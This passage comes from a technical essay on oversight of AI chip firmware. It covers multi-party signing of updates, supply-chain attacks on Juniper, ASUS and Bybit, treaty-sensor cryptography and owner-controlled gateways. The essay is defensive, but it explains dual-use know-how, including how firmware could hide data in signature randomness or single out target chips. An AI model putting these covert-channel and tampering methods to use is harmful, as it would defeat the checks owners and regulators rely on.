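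An order to drop the foreign holder is harder to enforce on chips already in use. If they accept firmware only with that holder's signature, the manufacturer would need the holder to sign the update that removes it from the list. Until then, the government could stop its manufacturer from signing anything, leaving flaws unrepaired until owners gave in or bought new chips. If the chips need operating licences, the government could put the same pressure on owners much faster by withholding renewals.

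This protection also depends on nobody being able to bypass the list. If the chips had an override key like Caliptra's, a court could order the manufacturer to use it to override a foreign approver. Designers could leave out the override key and fix the approvers' public keys in hardware. The chips would then keep requiring a foreign signature whatever the manufacturer's government ordered, but they would also keep accepting signatures made with a foreign approver's stolen key.

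## Altered firmware and payments that passed the signature check

Someone can get a harmful file signed without a court order or a stolen key. They can alter the file before the key holder signs it, or alter what the signers see on their screens, so that well-meaning people give it a genuine signature. Intruders did this at the network company Juniper and the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and may have done it at the computer maker ASUS.

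### Juniper: one changed number in official firmware

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls control the traffic that enters an organisation's network and run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. In December 2015 Juniper's chief information officer, Bob Worrall, reported in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (2015) that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the firewalls' firmware. One change let anyone who knew a master password take control of a firewall, and another let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, dates the first releases with the password to April 2014 and the first with the VPN weakness to September 2012, so Juniper had been distributing the VPN weakness for 39 months by the time of the announcement.

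A VPN needs random numbers that outsiders can't predict. ScreenOS made them with a generator called Dual EC, whose design includes a fixed public number, Q. Whoever chooses Q can also know a matching secret that lets them predict the generator's future output from a short stretch of it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues compared versions of ScreenOS in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q. A second generator should have disguised Dual EC's output, but an older programming error kept it from running. To confirm the effect, the team put their own Q into the firmware, recorded a VPN connection and decrypted it.

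Juniper alone held the signing key. Juniper Networks' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2012) describes how, in a slightly earlier release, the firewall verifies the firmware's signature at every start and before every update once a customer has loaded Juniper's public key. The intruders apparently reached the system that hosted the source code but not the developers' keys, according to *Juniper Incident*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks kept by CNCF, an open-source foundation. They did not need the keys, because Juniper's release staff would have signed the altered code believing it was an ordinary maintenance release. CIRCL sensibly advised customers to compare the hash of the repaired firmware with Juniper's own list, but the altered releases would have passed the same test.

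Accounts differ on where the intruders made the change. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) said the intruders could review and change the source code while bypassing the measures protecting it. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), which draws on an internal document and people involved in the investigation, reports that they altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new versions for release. Juniper had noticed break-ins in 2012 and 2014. It knew after the first that somebody had stolen ScreenOS source code, but it thought both were thefts of trade secrets. Bloomberg's sources blame APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence.

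An intruder could do the same to a governed chip that encrypts its location reports. If the firmware's random numbers became predictable, anyone who recorded the traffic could read the reports. The licensing agency would still receive and read every report, so nothing would seem wrong.

### ASUS: a million recipients and 600 targets

ASUS installs a program called Live Update on most of its computers to deliver firmware, drivers and applications. At least from June to November 2018, some copies of the program contained a backdoor. The security company Kaspersky (2019) estimated that the attack might have affected more than a million users. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, put the number of potentially affected computers at about 500,000 in its *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019).

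The attackers were after very few of these computers. The altered program looked for particular MAC addresses, the numbers that identify network adapters. Kaspersky reports on its research site, Securelist, that it extracted more than 600 such addresses from over 200 samples. Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer* explains that the number of targets was probably somewhat higher, because at least one address belonged to a virtual adapter that many computers share.

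Testing doesn't easily expose a targeted update of this kind. If 600 computers in a million are targets, a laboratory that tries the file on 50 computers picked at random has a chance of

1 − 0.9994⁵⁰,

or about 3%, of including even one target. The real chance is lower still, since an attacker would hardly put a security laboratory on the list. On AI chips the method would be simpler, because every chip already has a unique identity for attestation.

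The altered files carried valid ASUS certificates and came from ASUS's official servers. ASUS held the keys, but Kaspersky's accounts don't establish whether ASUS staff signed the files, thinking they were routine versions of the updater, or the attackers signed them themselves. Kaspersky found the attack at the end of January 2019, at least seven months after it began, and told ASUS on 31 January. iTnews' *ASUS users targeted in large supply chain attack* reports that Kaspersky credited the discovery to "a new technology in our products". Those products run on customers' computers and can examine the programs there. Nobody outside Nvidia can examine the encrypted firmware inside an H100 in this way, so a similar attack on AI chips might go undetected for longer.

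### Bybit: three approvals of a false description

Bybit kept a large reserve of cryptocurrency in a "cold wallet", an account whose keys are supposed to stay offline, and at least three people had to approve any transaction, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers viewed and approved transactions through a web page run by another company, Safe.

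Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* reports that attackers used a Safe developer's access to insert code into Safe's page on 19 February 2025. The code stayed dormant for almost 47 hours, until Bybit's signers opened a routine transaction. It then showed them the transfer they expected while giving them something else to sign. Thinking they were approving a payment, the signers in effect authorised a software update that replaced the program controlling the wallet with one written by the thieves. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the planted code disappeared from Safe's page two minutes after the thieves emptied the wallet.

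Observers of the public blockchain noticed the loss the same day, and Bybit confirmed it. Five days later, Bybit released an interim report by Sygnia, a security firm it had hired. DL News quotes the report as finding that the attack began in Safe's infrastructure, with no sign of a break-in at Bybit. A second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusion, according to DL News. The FBI said on 26 February that North Korea was responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion.

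| | Juniper | ASUS | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the keys | Juniper | ASUS | Several Bybit signers, at least three needed |
| What the signers believed they approved | A maintenance release | An ordinary updater, if ASUS staff signed it | A routine transfer |
| Time to discovery | 39 months for the VPN weakness, 20 for the password | At least seven months | The loss on the same day, the cause within five days |
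| Who discovered it | Juniper's own code reviewers | Kaspersky, an outside company | Blockchain observers and Bybit, then hired investigators |

Bybit discovered the attack quickly because money was missing. If the thieves had only wanted to watch its transactions, the signers might have kept using the altered page for months. The owner of a governed chip that reports too much might also fail to notice, because nothing would be missing.

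### Reading the source and rebuilding the file

Approvers of AI chip firmware would have to determine what the source code does and whether the file they are approving was built from that code. The Juniper case shows why these tasks need different methods.

For the second task, approvers can use reproducible builds. The manufacturer gives each approver the source code, the exact version of the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and all its settings. Each approver compiles the code on its own computer and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the manufacturer's file. The hashes differ if somebody has altered the file after compilation or the code on the manufacturer's build server.

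Getting identical results takes work, because compilers often insert the date or folder names into their output, or process files in an unpredictable order. Projects such as Debian, a version of Linux, and the Tor Browser have spent years removing these differences. The compiler can also be compromised. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described one that secretly adds a backdoor to what it compiles. If every approver used that compiler, their hashes would match, but all the files would contain the backdoor. At least one approver should therefore build its compiler from source, using an unrelated compiler.

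If Bloomberg's account is right, an approver who compiled a clean copy of ScreenOS's source in 2012 would have gotten a different hash from the release's and could have stopped it. But if the intruders changed the code in Juniper's main repository, as the company's letter suggests, every approver would have compiled the same altered source and gotten the same hash, so only someone reading the code could have caught the change.

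A reader of the code would have seen one long number in place of another. The number itself doesn't show whether somebody knows a secret that goes with it, and Juniper had never published how it chose the original. Approvers should therefore refuse any unexplained constant in code for encryption or random numbers, and ask for a derivation that they can repeat, for instance from the hash of a well-known sentence. Matthew Green, one of Checkoway's co-authors, told CyberScoop that "the only solution we have to this problem is transparency" (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*). Transparency makes discovery possible, but somebody still has to look. Juniper's engineers had access to this code for more than three years before they noticed the change.

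Reading all the code takes a lot of work. *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products* (Worrall, 2016) says that when Juniper checked its other operating system, Junos OS, after the breach, it concentrated on "hot spots" such as VPN, encryption and authentication code, even with help from an outside security organisation. On a governed chip, the hot spots would include any code that sends data, reads the chip's identity, generates random numbers or checks signatures. Approvers could read every change to that code and sample the other changes. The ASUS attackers' code would have stood out, since an updater has little reason to compare network adapters' addresses with a stored list. But a list can consist of hashes, so a reader might learn that the firmware singles out certain chips without learning whose they are.

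### What a signature should commit the signer to

An approver that signs whatever the manufacturer sends protects owners from little more than a thief who has stolen only the manufacturer's key. To protect them from hidden reporting, the approver would have to sign only after rebuilding the file, reading the changes and finding no reporting beyond what the manufacturer declared. The chip can't check whether the approver did this, so a contract or treaty has to require it. Each approver could also publish a short record of what it examined, which would at least make a careless signature embarrassing later.

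A plain k-of-n count also wastes some of what the inspectors find. Suppose five approvers examine an update with a hidden report, and each independently has a 40% chance of noticing it. These figures are invented. Under a 3-of-5 rule the update passes if at least three of them miss the report and sign, and the chance of that is 68%, even though in most of those cases one or two approvers have refused for a good reason. If a single documented objection instead suspends the update until the others have examined the point, it passes only when all five miss it. That chance is

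0.6⁵,

or about 8%. An approver could abuse this power to stall updates, so the suspension should be short, perhaps two weeks, and the objector should have to identify the lines of code in question. After that the ordinary count would decide.

The 40% matters most here, and nobody would know its real value. An auditor could estimate it by occasionally submitting a test update with a harmless hidden report and counting how many approvers notice. The test update would be signed with a key that no chip in service accepts. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly.

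### Separate signing equipment

Bybit's rule required at least three approvals, but the signers all relied on a page from one supplier, Safe, to know what they were approving. By changing that page, the attackers defeated every approval at once. According to DL News, Safe said that Sygnia had found no vulnerability in the published source code. But the page that the signers' browsers loaded differed from the published version, and nobody compared the two before signing.

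Firmware approvers can avoid this by getting the expected hash from their own build and reading the actual hash on a signing device with its own screen. The computer that prepares the update then has no part in the comparison. They need to compare all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash, because a forger who can vary unimportant parts of a file would need only about 4.3 billion attempts to match the first eight, which would take an ordinary computer hours at most.

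The device protects only approvers who know in advance what hash to expect. An approver who has not rebuilt the firmware cannot tell a correct hash from a wrong one, even on a trustworthy screen. If all five approvers buy the same model of signing device, a single flaw could deceive them all, so they should use devices from different makers and set them up without the manufacturers' help.

### A statement of what is newly reported

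The invented company learned from the release notes only that version 2 had "improved location reporting". A plain statement of changes would have listed what was added to the daily message: the chip's hourly activity and its neighbours' identities. It would also have named the recipient and the most detailed setting the firmware allows. The manufacturer would sign this statement together with the firmware's hash, so that it couldn't later claim to have described a different version.

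A manufacturer's statement could leave something out, just as Safe's altered page did. Approvers could test the statement by running the new version on a few chips and recording everything they send. Because the messages are encrypted and may all be padded to the same length, the test chips would have to encrypt their reports to a key that the approvers hold. The test should reveal an extra field that every chip sends, but it won't reveal one that is sent only by certain chips or only after a certain date. The owner could still use a false statement later as evidence for a claim against the manufacturer.

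### Waiting periods and urgent patches

A waiting period between publishing an update and letting chips run it gives owners and outside researchers time to object. The approvers could enforce it by withholding their signatures until the period ends. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this works only if at least three approvers wait. Alternatively, a chip with a reliable clock could count 30 days from when its owner loads the file, although an owner who loads it late would also run it late.

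How soon tampering is discovered depends much more on whether somebody has the means and a reason to look than on the length of the wait. Thirty days is far shorter than Juniper's 39 months, but hardly anyone was looking during those months. After Juniper announced the problem on 17 December 2015, several teams found the master password by 20 December, as CIRCL records, because they knew it was there and could compare the old firmware with the repaired version. In Bybit's case, even one day might have been enough if the wallet had held the signed instruction that long before carrying it out, since anybody checking it with different software would have seen that it was not an ordinary transfer.

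The same three days make it risky to publish a security patch long before it can be installed. Attackers soon tried the published password on firewalls whose owners had not yet updated them. If the makers of a governed chip published a repair 30 days before any chip would accept it, and attackers needed three days to work out the flaw, every chip would be open to attack for 27 days.

Approvers could review most urgent patches in private. AMD took about three months to release the fix for its microcode flaw, so approvers who had signed a secrecy agreement could have read and rebuilt the code while AMD was still testing it, without delaying the release. The source could become public once most owners had installed the fix. Private review has a serious drawback if the approvers are states, because each would learn of a flaw in its rivals' chips before the rivals could fix it. A state's laboratory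 might keep the flaw secret from its own intelligence service, but the other states would have little reason to believe that it had.

For flaws that leave no time even for that, a small emergency patch that expires after a month without full approval could skip the wait, provided that it adds no messages, recipients or fields. If the patch expires, the chip must either stop or return to the version with the flaw. Returning is possible only if the designers leave the rollback counter unchanged until the review is over, which would also let an owner who wants to exploit the flaw reload the old version during that month. Stopping the chip protects the rule better but penalizes owners if the approvers are late. If the patch contains no new reporting, the approvers should usually be able to confirm that in time, so stopping seems the better default for a chip that enforces a treaty limit. It seems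 excessive for a chip that only reports its location.

### One release for every customer

If the manufacturer may publish only one file for each version, it can't secretly give one customer a different file. Customers could compare their file's hash with a public, tamper-evident log of releases that anyone can copy. This would have made the ASUS attack harder, because Kaspersky's samples did not all carry the same list of targets, so some customers' files would have differed from the logged version. The attackers could still have put all 600 addresses in one file and got it into the log as the official release. The approvers would then have had to find the list by reading the code.

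Governments may want the differences that this rule forbids. The House amendment to the Chip Security Act, for example, allows different mechanisms for different regions and parties. A manufacturer could put every region's rules in one release and select among them with a setting that the chip's attestation report includes. An owner in Malaysia could then read the French rules and confirm that its own chips follow the Malaysian ones. Designers should give the firmware access only to the region, and keep the chip's individual identity inside the part that signs attestation reports. Firmware that can't read a chip's identity can't easily single out that chip, though it might still identify a customer by its network or the programs it runs.

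### Firmware that the manufacturer keeps secret

Nvidia encrypts its firmware, and few chipmakers would want to show their code to rivals or foreign governments. Manufacturers can let approvers read the code in a controlled room but not take copies away. Huawei has done something like this in Britain since 2010, at a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examine its products for the government. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that staff could not reproduce Huawei's builds, so it could not be confident that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. A reading room for AI chip firmware would therefore need its own compiler and enough computing power to rebuild the file, and approvers would have to be allowed to take the rebuilt file's hash out.

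When firmware is encrypted, the approvers' signatures should cover the hash of the unencrypted firmware, and the chip should check them after decrypting the file. Otherwise the approvers would be signing an encrypted file that they could not match to the code they had read.

A manufacturer might offer to open only the part of the firmware that reports and enforces rules, much as Nvidia published its Fleet Intelligence agent. This is a reasonable compromise if the hardware prevents the closed firmware from reading or changing what the open part does. On current Nvidia chips it probably wouldn't be enough, because the main management processor reportedly has access to the whole chip. Closed code running there could collect the same data and send it out by another route, which approvers couldn't discover by reading the open part.

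## Treaty sensors: letting the host read every message

A chip's owner can limit what its firmware sends, even if nobody outside the manufacturer can read that firmware. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on a similar problem from the early 1970s. Under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, the United States would have buried seismometers in Soviet soil to detect secret explosions, and the Soviet Union would presumably have done the same in America. The state receiving the readings (the monitor) needed to know that the state with the sensor on its territory (the host) had not altered them, while the host needed to know that the sensor sent only seismic data.

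### Who held the keys

The obvious solution was to encrypt the readings with a key that only the sensor and the monitor had. The host then couldn't fake normal readings while it tested a bomb, but it also couldn't read what was leaving its territory. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a proposed remedy in which the host would record the encrypted messages and the monitor would give it each month's key at the end of that month. By then any spying would have succeeded, and handing over keys more often would have made them harder to manage safely.

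Campbell, Craft and Snyder (1997) date a compromise to the early 1970s. The sensor would send its readings in readable form, followed by an authentication code computed from the readings and a secret key. The monitor had the same key and could recompute the code to check it. The host could read the data and then encrypt the whole message to keep it from outsiders. But the host had to trust the code without checking it, because the key needed to check it would also have let the host alter the readings and compute a matching code.

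Public-key cryptography solved this by separating the power to read a message from the power to write one. In the scheme that Adleman and Rivest describe, the United States makes a pair of keys, seals the private one inside the sensor and gives the Soviet Union the public one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with a 48-bit reading. The sensor adds 16 zeros and encodes all 64 bits with the private key. The host decodes the message before letting it leave, and sees the reading and the zeros. If the host makes up a coded message, it has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of decoding to something that ends in 16 zeros.

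This was enough for the two states but not for anyone judging a dispute between them. A Soviet government accused of a test could say the Americans had kept a copy of the private key and forged the record. Gustavus Simmons, the Sandia mathematician who did much of this work, presented a solution in his 1988 article *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. It chains two or more authentication channels so each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In a simple version, the host and the monitor would each put a signing device in the station, and a record would count only with both signatures. A state that disliked a record could publish its own key and claim a forgery, but the other state's signature would still be valid.

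| Design | Who held the keys | What the host could check | Who could forge a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted readings | The monitor and the sensor shared one secret key | Nothing until the monitor surrendered the key | The monitor |
| Readable data with an authentication code | The monitor and the sensor shared one secret key | The readings but not the code | The monitor |
| Public-key messages | The sensor held the private key, which the monitor had made; both states had the public key | The whole message before it left | The monitor, if it had kept a copy |
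| Chained signatures | Each party had its own private key | The readings and every signature | Only all the parties together |

Public keys matter even more when a treaty has many members, because with a shared secret key, every state that could check a record could also forge one. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring.

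### A message hidden in a signature

Simmons also found that a sensor could send hidden information even if the host could read every message. In his example, the sensor secretly has two private keys. They encode the same reading differently, but the host's public key decodes both versions to that reading. The sensor uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The monitor knows both keys, so it can encode the reading each way and see which version it received. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

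This kind of channel uses up some of the protection against forgery. If the sensor in the 16-zero example hid ten bits in each message, only six would be left to authenticate it, and the host's chance of forging a message successfully would rise to 1 in 64.

Ten bits can be worth a lot to an enemy. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. This time the United States was the host. It would have passed on signed messages that it could not forge. Ten bits have

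2¹⁰ = 1,024

possible values, so a signature with ten hidden bits could identify one occupied silo. An attacker who knew all the occupied silos would not have to aim at the empty ones. The earliest channels carried only a couple of bits, so identifying a silo would have taken about five messages. By 1998 Simmons thought that a couple of hundred bits might fit in one signature, enough for 20 silos.

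The history behind the example is uncertain. A blog post, *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), reports a reader's view that the arms treaty of that period did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles. The post suggests that Simmons may have confused them with a later type, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the type of missile.

Ordinary digital signatures make hiding data easier because many of them start with a random number. In the small Schnorr example used earlier for threshold signing, the secret key x was 5, the number c was 4, the signer's random number r was 15, and the signature contained

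z = r + c × x = 35.

Anyone who knows the key can recover r = 35 − 4 × 5 = 15. If the signer chose 15 to encode a message, the signature delivers that message secretly and still passes the usual check. A careful signer would encrypt the message first, since an outsider who guessed r could calculate the key. Simmons showed that two earlier signature schemes could also carry hidden messages, and in those schemes the hidden message could be as long as the visible one.

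Two hundred bits is 25 bytes, and in the invented example, the hourly activity record in version 2 of the firmware took 24 bytes a day. The manufacturer could therefore have left the daily message as a two-letter country code, readable by everyone, and hidden the whole activity record in the message's signature.

To read the hidden message, the agency would need the chip's attestation key. The manufacturer might have kept a copy of that key or be able to derive it. Firmware can also hide a few bits for a reader who doesn't have the key. To hide ten bits, the firmware signs the same report repeatedly, with a new random number each time, until the first ten bits of the signature match them. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

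### An exit that the owner controls

Campbell and colleagues point out that a sensor that accepts no commands can be more secure than one that does. An updatable chip lacks this advantage, so a limit on reporting has to be in fixed circuits or in separate equipment belonging to the owner, where an update can't reach it.

The owner could put its own small computer, called a gateway, between the chips and the outside network. The chip would sign its report and send it to the gateway unencrypted. The gateway would check the signature, the length and the permitted values of each field, then encrypt the report for the agency and send it at a fixed time. In the invented example, the chip encrypted the message, so the company couldn't read it. If the owner encrypts last, as in the early Sandia design, it can read every report and still keep it secret from outsiders.

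There are about 250 country codes, so a message that contains only one of them can carry at most eight bits. To use those bits for something else, the chip would have to report the wrong country, and the owner would notice. The fixed time prevents the chip from signalling by sending early or late. It also helps the agency. As Campbell and colleagues note about treaty sensors, a monitor that requests data only when it is suspicious reveals its suspicions.

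The agency doesn't have to trust the gateway, because the owner can't change a report without invalidating the chip's signature. The owner can only withhold reports. Numbering them would reveal any gaps, which the agency could treat as a reason to visit. As in the 1988 design, each side relies on the part it supplied.

### Signatures without a free choice

A gateway can't detect whether a random-looking signature contains a hidden message, so the chip should use a scheme that gives each report exactly one valid signature under a given key. RSA with a fixed way of padding the hash does this, provided the key is an ordinary one. A specially made key could allow Simmons's trick of two encodings for one reading.

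ECDSA, which many current chips use, lets the signer choose a random number for each signature. Engineers often make the signer calculate this number from the key and the message, which protects the key if the random number generator is poor. But the owner can't confirm that the chip followed this rule, because the owner doesn't have the key. Fixed signing hardware would help if the owner trusts whoever built it.

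A large quantum computer would break RSA but not LMS. An LMS signature normally includes a random string, so the designers would have to prescribe that string and the order in which the chip uses its one-time keys. A tree of 32,768 keys would last almost 90 years at one report a day, but less than four years at one an hour. The chip would also need to keep a record of used keys that survives a power cut.

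The report must also leave the firmware no free choices. If the firmware can alter an unimportant field, such as the fractions of a second in a timestamp, it can keep changing that field until even an RSA signature begins with a chosen set of bits.

Some designs require the chip to send out random numbers. Petrie's off-switch sends about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which is far more room than the Soviet Union would have needed for all 1,000 silos. The chip and its owner could choose each nonce together instead:

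1. The chip picks a random number a and shows the owner its hash.
2. The owner picks a random number b and gives it to the chip.
3. The chip reveals a, the owner checks it against the hash, and both use a ⊕ b as the nonce.

The chip commits to a before it receives b, so it can't choose the nonce. The owner picks b before seeing a, so the owner can't bring back an old nonce to reuse an old licence. Only a ⊕ b leaves the building. This exchange would make the off-switch's circuits somewhat larger, and the chip could still leak a little information by refusing to finish for certain results.

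### Links that carry data only inwards

A data diode can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at the outer end and only a receiver at the inner end. If the chips' management network has no other connection to the outside, firmware and licences can come in but reports can't get out.

Petrie's 2024 licence works at such a site because the owner has to send out a list of chip identities only once, but the chip must have fuse bits left to record used licences. If the licences state a minimum firmware version, the regulator can force a security update without receiving anything from the site. Petrie's off-switch doesn't work there because a nonce has to leave the site before each licence comes in.

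The diode protects the owner's secrets, but an update could still stop the chips. Firmware could also store secrets until someone sold the chip or sent it for repair. A data centre that serves customers also has to send them answers, and altered firmware could try to hide data in those answers. An inward-only link is therefore most useful for a closed research site. At a commercial data centre, it can cover the management network, but the owner still has to watch the customers' traffic.

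### Circuits that cannot reach the data

In the invented example, version 2 needed an hourly reading of each chip's activity. Suppose the processor that writes the reports were wired only to a counter whose circuits release one total every 24 hours. No firmware on that processor could then produce an hourly record, regardless of who signed the firmware.

Arms inspectors use a similar idea to examine nuclear warheads. The detector sits behind an "information barrier" that can reduce a detailed measurement to a yes or a no, so that the inspectors don't learn how the warhead is built. An AI chip could likewise report only whether it had stayed below a limit. But the barrier also leaves inspectors with less evidence that the equipment is working as promised.

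On current Nvidia chips, the main management processor reportedly has access to everything, so an isolated counter would add little protection unless that processor also could not send reports. Designers would have to separate the two and then check that nothing else, such as shared memory, connects them.

### What each limit rules out later

A regulator can't always tell in advance which measurements it will need, especially while training methods keep changing. A limit that prevents an abusive update will also prevent a sensible one that needs the same data.

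| Limit | Abuse it prevents | Later check it rules out or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format of a country code | Adding hourly activity or neighbours' identities | Using cluster size to test a developer's claims about a training run |
| Review before release | Sending a report that the owner has not read | Precise timed pings, since the review would delay each reply |
| One prescribed type of signature | Hiding data in random choices | Changing to a different type if somebody breaks this one |
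| Inward-only link | Sending any report by that route | Remote proof that the chips run a repaired version |
| One activity total a day | Following work hour by hour | Detecting a large run that starts and finishes within a day |

Designers could leave spare room in the report for future fields. With a maximum of 64 bytes, the two-letter country code leaves 62 unused. But someone could use those 62 bytes to leak the hourly record, or three neighbours' identities a day, which would expose all 71 in 24 days. The owner's gateway should therefore require the unused bytes to be zero until the owner has agreed to a new field.

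Where the designers put the limit determines how hard it is to correct a mistake. Changing a limit in the chip's circuits takes years, because new hardware has to replace the old chips. The owner could change a limit in its own gateway in a day, and a legislature could order it to do so. The gateway is therefore the better place for most limits on format, since reporting could still expand, but only with the owner's knowledge. A limit there gives little protection to people who rent the chips, because the owner might agree to report on their work. Limits in the circuits are safer for them. The most useful ones would prevent the reporting processor from accessing the contents of memory, since a rule about location or total computation doesn't require that access.

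### Chip proposals from 2025 and 2026

No chip proposal from these two years appears to adopt the full set of limits. The flexHEG reports of 2025 come closest, with open firmware and an owner who can refuse to verify a claim, but updatable firmware would still determine what a report could contain. Petrie's off-switch uses fixed circuits but has to send out its nonces. Nvidia could replace its Fleet Intelligence agent with one that collects more.

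Dalrymple and his co-authors gave up on a permanent ban on "phoning home" partly because it would require an exact definition of the phrase. A limit on the size of reports avoids that difficulty, since a circuit can count the bytes leaving a chip without interpreting them. The limit would prevent a firmware update from sending more data than allowed through the reporting channel, though a government could still demand the same information from the owner.
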